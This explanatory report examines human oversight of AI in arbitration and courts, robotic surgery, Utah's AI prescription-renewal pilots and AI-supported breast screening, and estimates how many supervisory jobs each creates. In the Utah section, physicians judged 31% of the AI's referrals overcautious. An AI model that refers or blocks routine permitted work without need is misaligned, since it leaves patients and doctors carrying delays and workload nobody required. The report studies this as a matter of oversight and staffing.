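The association's figures for speed also differ. It advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster, but it told Bloomberg Government, for *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), that case times could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40–50%. Under its rules, a case would take 45 business days, or about nine weeks, if the parties used all their time to respond and file documents and the arbitrator took all five days, not counting the feedback stage. Cases can finish in the shorter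 times only if the parties file early.

### Awards that courts refuse to enforce

In April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an award by an arbitrator who had relied on AI without checking it. The dispute was between an association of care providers and the public health service. AI had invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), which calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

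The court's reasoning matters because courts seldom reopen an arbitrator's decision. Gowling WLG explains that the judge rejected another of the challengers' arguments because an arbitrator's error of law is not grounds for annulment. The court treated the invented citations differently because the parties had agreed to a decision by an arbitrator, and it held that this arbitrator had handed part of the decision to software. It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award may stand if AI played only a minor part, but here the invented sources were at the core of the reasoning.

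American courts might be more forgiving of arbitrators who use AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, but a federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award under federal law, which generally keeps courts from examining an arbitrator's reasoning.

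California has since tightened its own law with SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, and from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, 2026). California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year.

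It is unclear whether this outlaws the AI Arbitrator. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded that an earlier draft would have kept the tool out of arbitrations based in California. That reading is plausible because the association, in its rules, asks the parties to let the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case." But the parties agree to that step and the human arbitrator can rewrite everything, so a court could reasonably find that the arbitrator has delegated nothing. Horton also thinks that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

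### Court rules and the posts they create

Most court systems that have written rules on AI let judges use it and hold them responsible for the result. Some also require a person to make the decision.

| Court system | Rule | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | Supreme People's Court opinions, 2022 | AI may not decide in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes, and its output is for reference only |
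| Canada's Federal Court | Interim principles, 2023 | The court will not use AI to make judgments or orders without first consulting the public |
| Colombia | Constitutional Court ruling T-323, 2024 | AI may support judges but may not replace their reasoning |
| Brazil | National Council of Justice Resolution 615, 2025 | Judges may use AI drafts if they review them and take responsibility |
| England and Wales | Guidance for judges, updated in 2025 | Useful for tasks such as summarising, but not recommended for legal research or analysis |
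| US federal courts | Interim guidance, 2025 | Judges should not delegate core functions such as deciding cases |
| California | Rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80, 2025 | Courts that allow generative AI need a policy, and users must take reasonable steps to verify its output |

The Chinese rule is the firmest, but in practice it may not differ much from the Brazilian one. Both let a judge adopt an AI's suggestion after reading it, and neither sets how long the judge should spend reading. The EU's AI Act will add oversight duties for courts from December 2027.

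These rules have created very few jobs. Brazil's resolution set up a national committee to oversee AI in the courts, but its work falls mostly to judges and officials who already have posts. The judiciary in England and Wales made Colin Birss, already a senior judge, its lead judge for AI. The chief AI officer at the Ministry of Justice there does hold a new post and runs a dedicated unit. However, the unit serves prisons and probation as well as courts, and its staff build and assess tools instead of checking rulings.

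None of the rules in the table requires a court to hire someone to review AI-assisted rulings. Judges, research attorneys, clerks and sometimes lawyers do the checking. SB 574, for instance, bars court filings with citations that a responsible attorney hasn't personally verified. A separate post would make most sense for testing tools and recording their errors, since that work is the same for every judge in a building. One full-time AI officer in each of California's 58 trial courts would add 58 jobs. Small courts would probably share an officer or give the work to their existing technology staff, so the real number would be lower.

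### Signing a draft and judging a case

Judges have long signed text that other people wrote. A law clerk may draft an entire opinion, but the judge who adopts it still decides the case. On this view, an AI draft changes little. The losing party still gets written reasons and can appeal, and the appeal court considers whether those reasons are right, regardless of who drafted them. If software handles the routine paragraphs, a judge with a heavy caseload may also have more time for hard questions.

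The comparison with clerks has weaknesses. A judge can ask a clerk why the draft leaves out a case, and the clerk can report what they read and where they hesitated. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but it may sound plausible and have little connection to how the model produced the draft. A clerk has also usually discussed the case with the judge before writing, whereas an AI draft may arrive before the judge has formed any view.

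A Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT while deciding whether an autistic child's health insurer should cover the cost of treatment and transport. Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because the judge had reached a reasoned decision before using the software. A court could apply this test by having judges write a few lines on the likely outcome before they open an AI draft. The note would take minutes, and it would also provide a record of how often the draft changed the judge's mind.

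A judge's written reasons explain the result and show the losing side that somebody considered its arguments. Writing them also forces the judge to notice when an argument doesn't hold together. Many judges describe starting an opinion one way and finding that it "won't write." A fluent AI draft removes that warning, because software can make either outcome read well. This seems to me the most serious objection to AI drafts, and checking citations carefully doesn't address it.

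AI and human judges also appear to weigh different things. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not, while sympathy swayed the judges. People who want the law applied strictly may prefer the model's approach, but those who think judges should temper the law in hard cases will want a judge who notices when an AI draft has failed to do so.

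The right to appeal protects people only if they can see what to challenge. New Jersey's bail formula is public, so a defence lawyer can recalculate the score and point out that it counts someone else's conviction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score whose workings were secret, but not to let it determine the sentence. It also required a written warning about the score's limits. Parties who receive a tentative ruling in Los Angeles can at least see the proposed reasoning and challenge it at the hearing.

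Parties who use the AI Arbitrator can correct its summaries, but they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. After the award, they have ten business days to request corrections, and only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. Courts rarely look at the reasoning after that, so the human arbitrator's review is usually the last chance to catch a mistake in it.

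## Surgery

Unlike a judge, who can put a doubtful AI draft aside until the next day, a surgeon may have only a second or two to stop a robot from cutting the wrong tissue, and can't undo the cut. Hospitals therefore still assign a surgeon to each operation, however much of it the robot performs. AI has changed what some surgeons do during an operation, but it has created very few supervisory jobs. This number could change if robots become able to stop safely and wait for help.

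### Six levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed the scale that most researchers use to describe how independently a surgical robot works.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements, sometimes scaled down | Makes every movement |
| 1: Robot assistance | Steadies or guides the instrument, or keeps it out of forbidden areas | Controls the instrument continuously |
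| 2: Task autonomy | Performs one task, such as a row of stitches | Marks where the task should happen, starts it, watches and intervenes if necessary |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Generates a strategy and carries it out | Chooses between strategies or approves one |
| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises the robot like a surgeon in training |
| 5: Full autonomy | Performs the entire operation | Nothing |

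The surgeon becomes a supervisor at Level 2, the first level at which the robot moves an instrument by itself. At Level 4, the surgeon also has to judge the robot's medical decisions.

Yang and colleagues point out that a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design while medical bodies license it as they license surgeons. Licensing robots would remove one of the legal guarantees of jobs for human surgeons.

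### The robots hospitals use

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. It put 42 of them (86%) at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5. The Level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The paper's version of the scale starts at Level 1, so the 86% includes robots such as the da Vinci, which only copies the surgeon's movements and would be at Level 0 on the original scale.

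Yang and colleagues wrote that a Level 3 robot can work without close oversight, but surgeons watch the monitor and the cutting tool while the bone-milling robot works. Lee and colleagues put the original Aquablation robot at Level 2. The newer HYDROS version arguably belongs at Level 3, because its software proposes landmarks for the surgeon to approve.

Surgery is less automated than a count of robot models suggests. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025, all with a surgeon controlling the instruments.

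Some surgeons think the technology is further along. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, wrote that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4, but named no Level 4 device in clinical use. *Surgery 4.0* gives laser eye surgery and bone milling as examples. But in both, the machine follows a plan the surgeon has set or approved and makes no medical decisions, which fits Level 2 or 3 better. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, reports that no Level 4 or 5 device is in clinical use, although it relies on Lee and colleagues' count. The exact level matters less for jobs than whether the surgeon can leave the room, which none of these machines allows.

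Robots are gaining autonomy in narrow tasks. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, some dental robots can reach the right spot in the mouth and drill the hole for an implant while a clinician watches. In March 2025 the FDA cleared a semi-autonomous knee-replacement robot from Monogram, which Zimmer Biomet (2025) has since bought. Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* reported that sales should begin in early 2027.

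More autonomous robots may take much longer to reach hospitals. Regulators could classify them as high-risk devices, which need the FDA's full approval. Yang and colleagues cite a survey in which approval cost companies $94 million and took 54 months on average, compared with $31 million and 10 months for clearance.

### The gallbladder experiment

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of a more autonomous robot. The robot, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), performed the middle part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. This part involves closing and cutting the bile duct and an artery. The robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on each tube and cuts each between the clips. It withdraws the instrument after every clip and cut, for a total of 17 tasks.

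*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes the two AI models that control the robot. Every three seconds, a planning model takes the five latest images from the camera inside the surgical area and produces an instruction for the next task, such as "place second clip on left tube". It can also produce a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". A yes-or-no flag determines whether the instruction or the correction goes to the movement model, which combines it with the camera images to generate about two seconds of motion for a da Vinci robot.

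The models learned by imitating people. *ImitateCholec* describes their training data, more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig specimens. In some, people deliberately began with a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. Recovery matters because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. A robot that completed each task 97% of the time and could never recover would finish all 17 tasks only about 60% of the time.

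SRT-H completed every task on all eight gallbladders without human correction. In tests, the planning model chose the right correction only 70% of the time, but it could try again three seconds later, which probably explains why those errors did so little harm. In one video on the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the robot is about to clip both tubes together when the planner redirects it to one.

The robot was nearly 41% slower than the one surgeon in the comparison, though its movements were smoother. Axel Krieger, who led the work, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so people could intervene. If a surgeon had to watch, a step that takes ten minutes by hand would occupy the surgeon for about 14, so the robot would increase the labour needed. Krieger hopes a tired surgeon could watch the robot do parts of an operation late in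 the day. That might make surgery safer, but it wouldn't let the surgeon treat more patients at once.

Eight successes are also too few to establish that a robot is safe. A robot that fails 31% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The gallbladders didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing, and the robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, which is usually a nurse's job.

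### Live animals and first patients

Many recent "robot surgeries" were remotely operated, so they provide little evidence about supervising an autonomous machine.

| Date | Operation | Patient | Who controlled the instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Holding back tissue, picking up gauze and placing clips | Live animal | The robot, autonomously |
| July 2025 | Knee replacement | Person in India | The robot, with a foot pedal to operate the cutting |
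| Early 2026 | Prostate removal | Person in Gibraltar | A surgeon in London, remotely |
| July 2026 | Two gallbladder removals | Live pigs | Surgeons, remotely, through humanoid robots |
| September 2026 | Appendix removal | Four live rabbits | The robot, with a surgeon choosing each phase |

Monogram called the knee operation the first fully autonomous use of a robotic saw on a patient, according to MedTech Dive. It was part of a trial of 102 operations with three months of follow-up. "Fully autonomous" here means the robot makes the cuts by itself, which is well below Level 5. Zimmer Biomet, Monogram's buyer, uses the phrase "surgeon-guided fully autonomous" in *Three Things You Won't Want to Miss*.

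In the July 2026 experiment reported in ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), every robot still needed an operator. One pig had a robot and a human assistant at its side, and the other had two robots. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* says the team had to recalibrate the robots several times and that the operations took much longer than they do with existing surgical robots.

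The rabbit experiment offers the best evidence on supervision. Yee and colleagues trained a robot on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing appendixes from four live rabbits, then used it on four others. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to indicate the phase (approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutter, or cutting). The robot completed the operation in three rabbits, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, an automatic limit stopped one arm before the robot could begin, and the surgeon operated by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

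The robot needed the surgeon's key presses because its own estimate of the phase of the operation matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In an earlier simulation, using the robot's estimate instead of the correct phase lowered the success rate from 81% to 25%.

### Watching, taking over and handling complications

Before the robot moves, the surgeon checks that the plan suits the patient and that the robot has located the patient's anatomy correctly, since even a perfect plan for a knee is dangerous if the robot is a centimetre off. The surgeon then watches the robot carry out the plan.

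Some errors happen too fast for anyone to catch. In the rabbit experiment, the instruments could move at up to five centimetres per second, and a surgeon might need a second to react. Yee and colleagues therefore built in automatic limits. The robot could apply the electric current that cuts tissue only if five conditions held, including that the cutting instrument's jaws were closed and that a human operator had enabled the current.

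This leaves the surgeon to catch slower errors of judgement, such as a robot heading for the wrong tube. It's hard to know when to step in, because a robot like SRT-H corrects many of its own mistakes. Taking over at every wobble defeats the purpose of using the robot, but a surgeon who waits to see if it recovers may step in too late. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, recommends stating in advance, for every automated function, how it can fail, how control passes to a person, who may override it and who is accountable.

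The patient may still be in danger after the robot stops. If an instrument has torn an artery, someone has to control the bleeding at once and may have to open the abdomen. A surgeon at a console first has to put on a sterile gown and gloves, so a colleague at the operating table needs to start treating the patient. Jacobs raises the same problem about the operation in Gibraltar, where the surgeon was more than 1,000 miles away. A remote surgeon needs a team beside the patient that can finish the operation by hand, so operating remotely may require more staff.

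### One surgeon for several rooms

A surgeon who must watch every second can supervise only one robot under the fan-out formula, because the robot's neglect time (how long it can work unattended) is zero. *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* argues that the human operator will limit the growth of robotic surgery until robots become more autonomous. But autonomy alone won't remove that limit, because a robot that can perform a whole operation but can't handle an interruption still needs a surgeon in the room.

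A robot operating without a surgeon present would have to detect when something was going wrong, stop with no vessel open and keep the patient stable for several minutes. Somebody in the room would also have to be able to control bleeding until the surgeon arrived. Milling bone comes closer to meeting these conditions than removing a gallbladder, because a mill can usually stop partway through without putting the patient in immediate danger.

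If one surgeon supervises robots in several operating rooms, two patients might need the surgeon at once. Suppose the surgeon covers four rooms, and each robot needs help 20% of the time at random moments. The work would fill 80% of the surgeon's day on average, but two or more rooms would need help at the same moment 18% of the time. With two rooms, that falls to 4%. An overlap causes a delay if the robots can wait, but may hurt a patient if they can't.

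US teaching hospitals already let senior surgeons run two overlapping operations. Medicare, the federal programme for older people, pays the surgeon for both if they are present for the critical parts of each and those parts don't coincide. Trainees or assistants do much of the rest, and another surgeon must be available when the senior one is busy. Sun and colleagues studied more than 66,000 operations (*JAMA*, 2019) and found no significant difference in deaths or complications overall between those that overlapped and those that didn't. However, overlapping operations took longer, and high-risk patients were more likely to die when their operations overlapped with others.

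A Level 4 robot could do the trainee's share under a similar rule, which would cut the number of surgeons needed for a fixed number of operations by up to half. Krieger expects each surgeon's caseload to double within ten years. If it does, and each surgeon covers two rooms, hospitals would need about as many surgeons as now.

### Precedents from anaesthesia and nerve monitoring

Anaesthesia is the clearest medical example of one doctor supervising several operations. Medicare's rules for medical direction let an anaesthetist direct up to four nurse anaesthetists at once. The doctor must examine each patient, prescribe the anaesthetic plan, take part in its most demanding parts (including putting the patient to sleep and waking them, where these apply), check on the patient often and stay close enough to deal with emergencies.

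When one doctor supervises four nurses giving anaesthetics in separate rooms, four operations need five people. Without the nurses, they would need four doctors. The jobs in this arrangement that add to the total are the nurses' jobs, and each nurse stays with one patient. Nurses were also giving anaesthetics long before Medicare set the ratio of one doctor to four rooms. If surgery followed this model, the new jobs would be for practitioners who each stayed with one robot and could handle the first minutes of an emergency. A forecast that counted only the supervising doctors would miss four-fifths of the staff.

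Anaesthetists can also be needed in two places at once. In a 2012 study in *Anesthesiology*, Epstein and Dexter used a hospital's records to estimate how often this would happen. With two rooms per doctor, at least one critical moment would lack a supervisor on 35% of days. With three rooms, it would happen on 99% of days. This is mostly because many operations start at the same time in the morning, so staggering the starts would help.

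Covering more operating rooms at once may also harm patients. In a 2022 *JAMA Surgery* study of nearly 580,000 operations, Burns and colleagues found that about 5.1% of patients died or had a serious complication when the anaesthetist covered an average of one to two operations at once, compared with about 5.8% at three to four. The study adjusted for differences between patients but did not assign them to anaesthetists at random, so the number of operations covered may not explain the whole difference.

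Nerve monitoring is the best precedent for a new occupation supervising AI in surgery. During some spine and brain operations, a technologist stimulates the patient's nerves and records the signals, because a weakening signal can warn the surgeon of damage. A neurologist often watches the same signals over the internet and may follow several operations at once. Since 2013, Medicare has paid remote doctors only for time they devote to a single patient.

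The technologists have their own job title and professional certification, and hospitals pay for them in addition to the surgical team, so their work would pass the test for new jobs. However, the neurologist can cover several rooms only because a technologist is in each one and the surgeon acts on the warnings. Like a Waymo agent, the neurologist advises whoever is in control. Nerve monitoring also gave surgeons new information, whereas a surgical robot takes over work they already do, so the robot may not add jobs in the same way.

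Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine shows that a machine can work without changing who does the job. The FDA approved it in 2013 to sedate healthy adults during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It tracked the patient's oxygen and breathing, regularly prompted them to squeeze a handset, and reduced the dose if they responded too slowly. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available but did not have to be in the room.

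Johnson & Johnson withdrew its sedation machine, Sedasys, in 2016 because of poor sales. It could provide only light sedation, while many American doctors and patients preferred deeper sedation. Anaesthetists had also opposed the machine, and the need for an expert on standby probably reduced the savings. If Sedasys had succeeded, it would have created hardly any supervisory jobs, because the doctor and nurse already in the room would have run it. It would also have reduced the work available to anaesthetists.

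### Who else works in the operating room

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts several new roles in the operating room. "Autonomy coordinators" would monitor automated work, robotics technicians would calibrate and repair the machines, and data scientists would check how well the AI performs. Nurses would supervise robots that hand over instruments or fetch supplies. These predictions are the views of a group of surgeons and engineers and are not based on data about vacancies or headcounts. According to the article, hospitals' finances will determine whether they hire new staff or retrain existing staff. The article also predicts that hospital engineers will take over work that robot makers' representatives do now, which would move jobs from robot makers to hospitals without adding any.

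The number of technicians may be modest. If each of the 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025 had required an extra hour of a technician's time, the work would have filled about 2,000 full-time jobs worldwide, at 1,600 hours a year each. Three hours per operation would have filled about 5,900. Both figures assume that nobody already does this work, but nurses and company representatives do some of it.

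Bedside assistants hold instruments, change tools and load clips during robotic surgery. They would be well suited to staying with an autonomous robot while the surgeon covered another room, but their work is also a target for automation. Researchers at UC San Diego want to build an autonomous surgical assistant, and *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes tests comparing one with human assistants of varying experience. If such machines work well, the operating room could need fewer assistants even as it gains a few technicians.

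## Diagnosis, screening and prescribing

A diagnosis or a repeat prescription can usually wait a few hours, unlike an operation. A doctor can therefore check an AI's work later, in a batch with other cases, or check only a sample, which gives hospitals more choice about how much human checking to pay for. In trials of AI-led consultations and breast screening, doctors spent less time on each patient, and the checkers were doctors doing a version of their existing work.

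### An AI that interviews the patient

AMIE is an experimental Google chatbot that conducts medical consultations by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a restricted version, g-AMIE, that interviews patients but may not give them a diagnosis or advice. A separate AI agent screens every reply and rewrites any that contains advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, a likely diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

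A primary care physician later opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The review comes before any action, but the physician can do it at any convenient time. At the telehealth company Alan, by contrast, a doctor must rate every reply the chatbot gives patients within 15 minutes, so the company needs doctors on standby.

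The study used 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Each actor played the same case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians graded the results.

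| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Interview contained no medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so differences between the two studies could explain some of the saving. Both studies also used typed conversations, and a doctor who talks to a patient might finish sooner.

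The accuracy figures also have limits. An AI grader compared each diagnosis with the case's known answer, although the human graders also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. The human interviewers had no training in the unusual task of taking a history without giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates clinicians. Actors also work from a script, while a real patient may have a condition nobody planned for.

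### Edits that made the diagnosis worse

The reviewers' edits lowered the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 13 of the 60 cases (21.7%), improved it in four and made no difference in the other 43. On diagnosis alone, patients would have done slightly better if the physicians had left the drafts unchanged.

The review still had value because physicians added missing tests, sent patients to more urgent care and corrected invented details. In one case, g-AMIE had overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The graders may also have disagreed with the reviewers about what a note is for. Reviewers often cut g-AMIE's long justifications, as a busy doctor might want, and a grader could have given the shorter version a lower score.

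Still, the graders approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and they usually complained of poor editing. Reviewers said that reading and correcting the notes took considerable effort. A hospital that counted on the full 40% saving might get hurried reviews, and it would need to measure whether its reviewers' edits helped.

### Utah's three phases

In a Utah pilot, software from the company Doctronic renews real patients' prescriptions for chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

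Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how human checking should decrease. All parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every AI decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every AI decision, after it takes effect |
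| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, every month |

Published accounts differ on what the 250 refers to, but the signed agreement specifies patients. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so that rule would have required doctors to check at least 2,250 prescriptions.

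The pilot started in January 2026 and was still in Phase 1 seven months later, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That article describes Phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, which contradicts both the agreement and the state's description in April. State officials wrote then that Phase 2 requires a clinician's review soon after each prescription. They also wrote that Doctronic must show consistent safety before Phase 2 begins, so reaching 250 patients is not enough. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, so the pilot could end before it produces much evidence about sampling.

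### How often doctors agreed with the AI

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

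The state also published a higher figure of 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. The second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but some of the renewals the first physician approved might have failed a second review. The sample was also small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing.

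About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in every disagreement as minor-to-moderate or lower. The state originally planned no independent evaluation but has since started one, and State of Utah slides list third-party validation of Doctronic's data among the changes to the pilot.

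These rates give a rough idea of how many doctors the scheme would need if it grew. Suppose the AI handles 100,000 requests a year, a doctor takes three minutes to check a renewal and ten to resolve a referral, and a full-time doctor works 1,600 hours a year. Checking all 72,000 renewals would take 2.3 full-time doctors, and resolving the 28,000 referrals would take 2.9, for a total of 5.2. Checking only a 10% sample of the renewals would reduce the total to 3.1.

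Almost all the remaining work would be handling exceptions, so the number of doctors needed would depend mainly on how often the AI refers cases to them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. If the system approved all the cases that doctors thought it was overcautious to refer, the total would fall to about 2.3.

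The low price of the service makes it hard to keep having a doctor check every renewal. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, MedBound Times reported. A three-minute check by a doctor who earns $120 an hour would cost $6, so the company would lose money on each renewal checked. Checking one in ten would cost an average of 60 cents per renewal.

### The licensing dispute

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. It also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision reserved for licensed practitioners, because someone has to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions each time. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

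The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. Physician approval answers the worry about current patients, but the board mainly objected to what happens when that approval ends.

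In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared Doctronic's AI with ordinary practice. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills without contacting the prescriber. The office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These are good reasons not to compare the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic treats.

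The office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also wanted patients on certain blood thinners to answer screening questions before each refill, see a physician at around 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year after that. If each of these twice-yearly reviews took 15 minutes, a physician would spend 30 minutes a year on each patient. Checking 10% of renewals, with four renewals a year, would take an average of just over a minute per patient each year. Some of these patients would see a physician anyway, but rules like this could preserve much more work for physicians than checking a sample of renewals does.

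Under the agreement, state regulators will not take action against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber and who has no contact with the patient. In the sampling phase, most prescriptions could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw them. Patients might still be able to sue that doctor, because the agreement leaves their legal claims intact. The office also asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice disclaimer from its terms of service.

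A supporter quoted in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* said the pilot upheld the principle of "doctor, not device". The phrase describes Phase 1 well but not Phase 3. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to fight for physician oversight. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

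Utah has extended the approach, and its Department of Commerce also has an agreement with the company Legion to renew mental health medicines. In October, the state added three more pilots that could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of them, from Nolla Health, writes initial prescriptions for acne creams. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the physician reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

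A state can waive only its own laws. The FDA could still decide that these systems are medical devices that need its permission, but it has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

The evidence is much stronger for breast screening than for prescribing. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard screening or to AI-supported screening. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

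In 2025, Hernström and colleagues published a report in *The Lancet Digital Health* on the workload and the cancers found. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. These covered interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
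| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI reduced readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Higher detection alone could have meant that screening was finding more harmless tumours, so the rate of interval cancers also matters. It was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the rate was very unlikely to have risen by more than about 18%. This is an impressive result for a system that needs little more than half the readings, though it comes from one country and one company's software.

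The reduction in jobs is small because radiologists read mammograms quickly. At 50 an hour, the 48,444 readings avoided in screening 53,000 women would have taken 969 hours, or 0.6 of a full-time radiologist's year. Detecting 76 more cancers also meant more biopsies and treatment. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, this arrangement would not reduce the number of readings.

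The AI in this trial decided how many people would read each image, but a radiologist still read every one. The trial created no separate supervisory job. It removed most of the second readings, which were a form of checking, and so made the remaining radiologist more important. Experiments on how people use AI advice can test whether a radiologist working alone would notice the AI's mistakes.

### Why the number of radiologists grew

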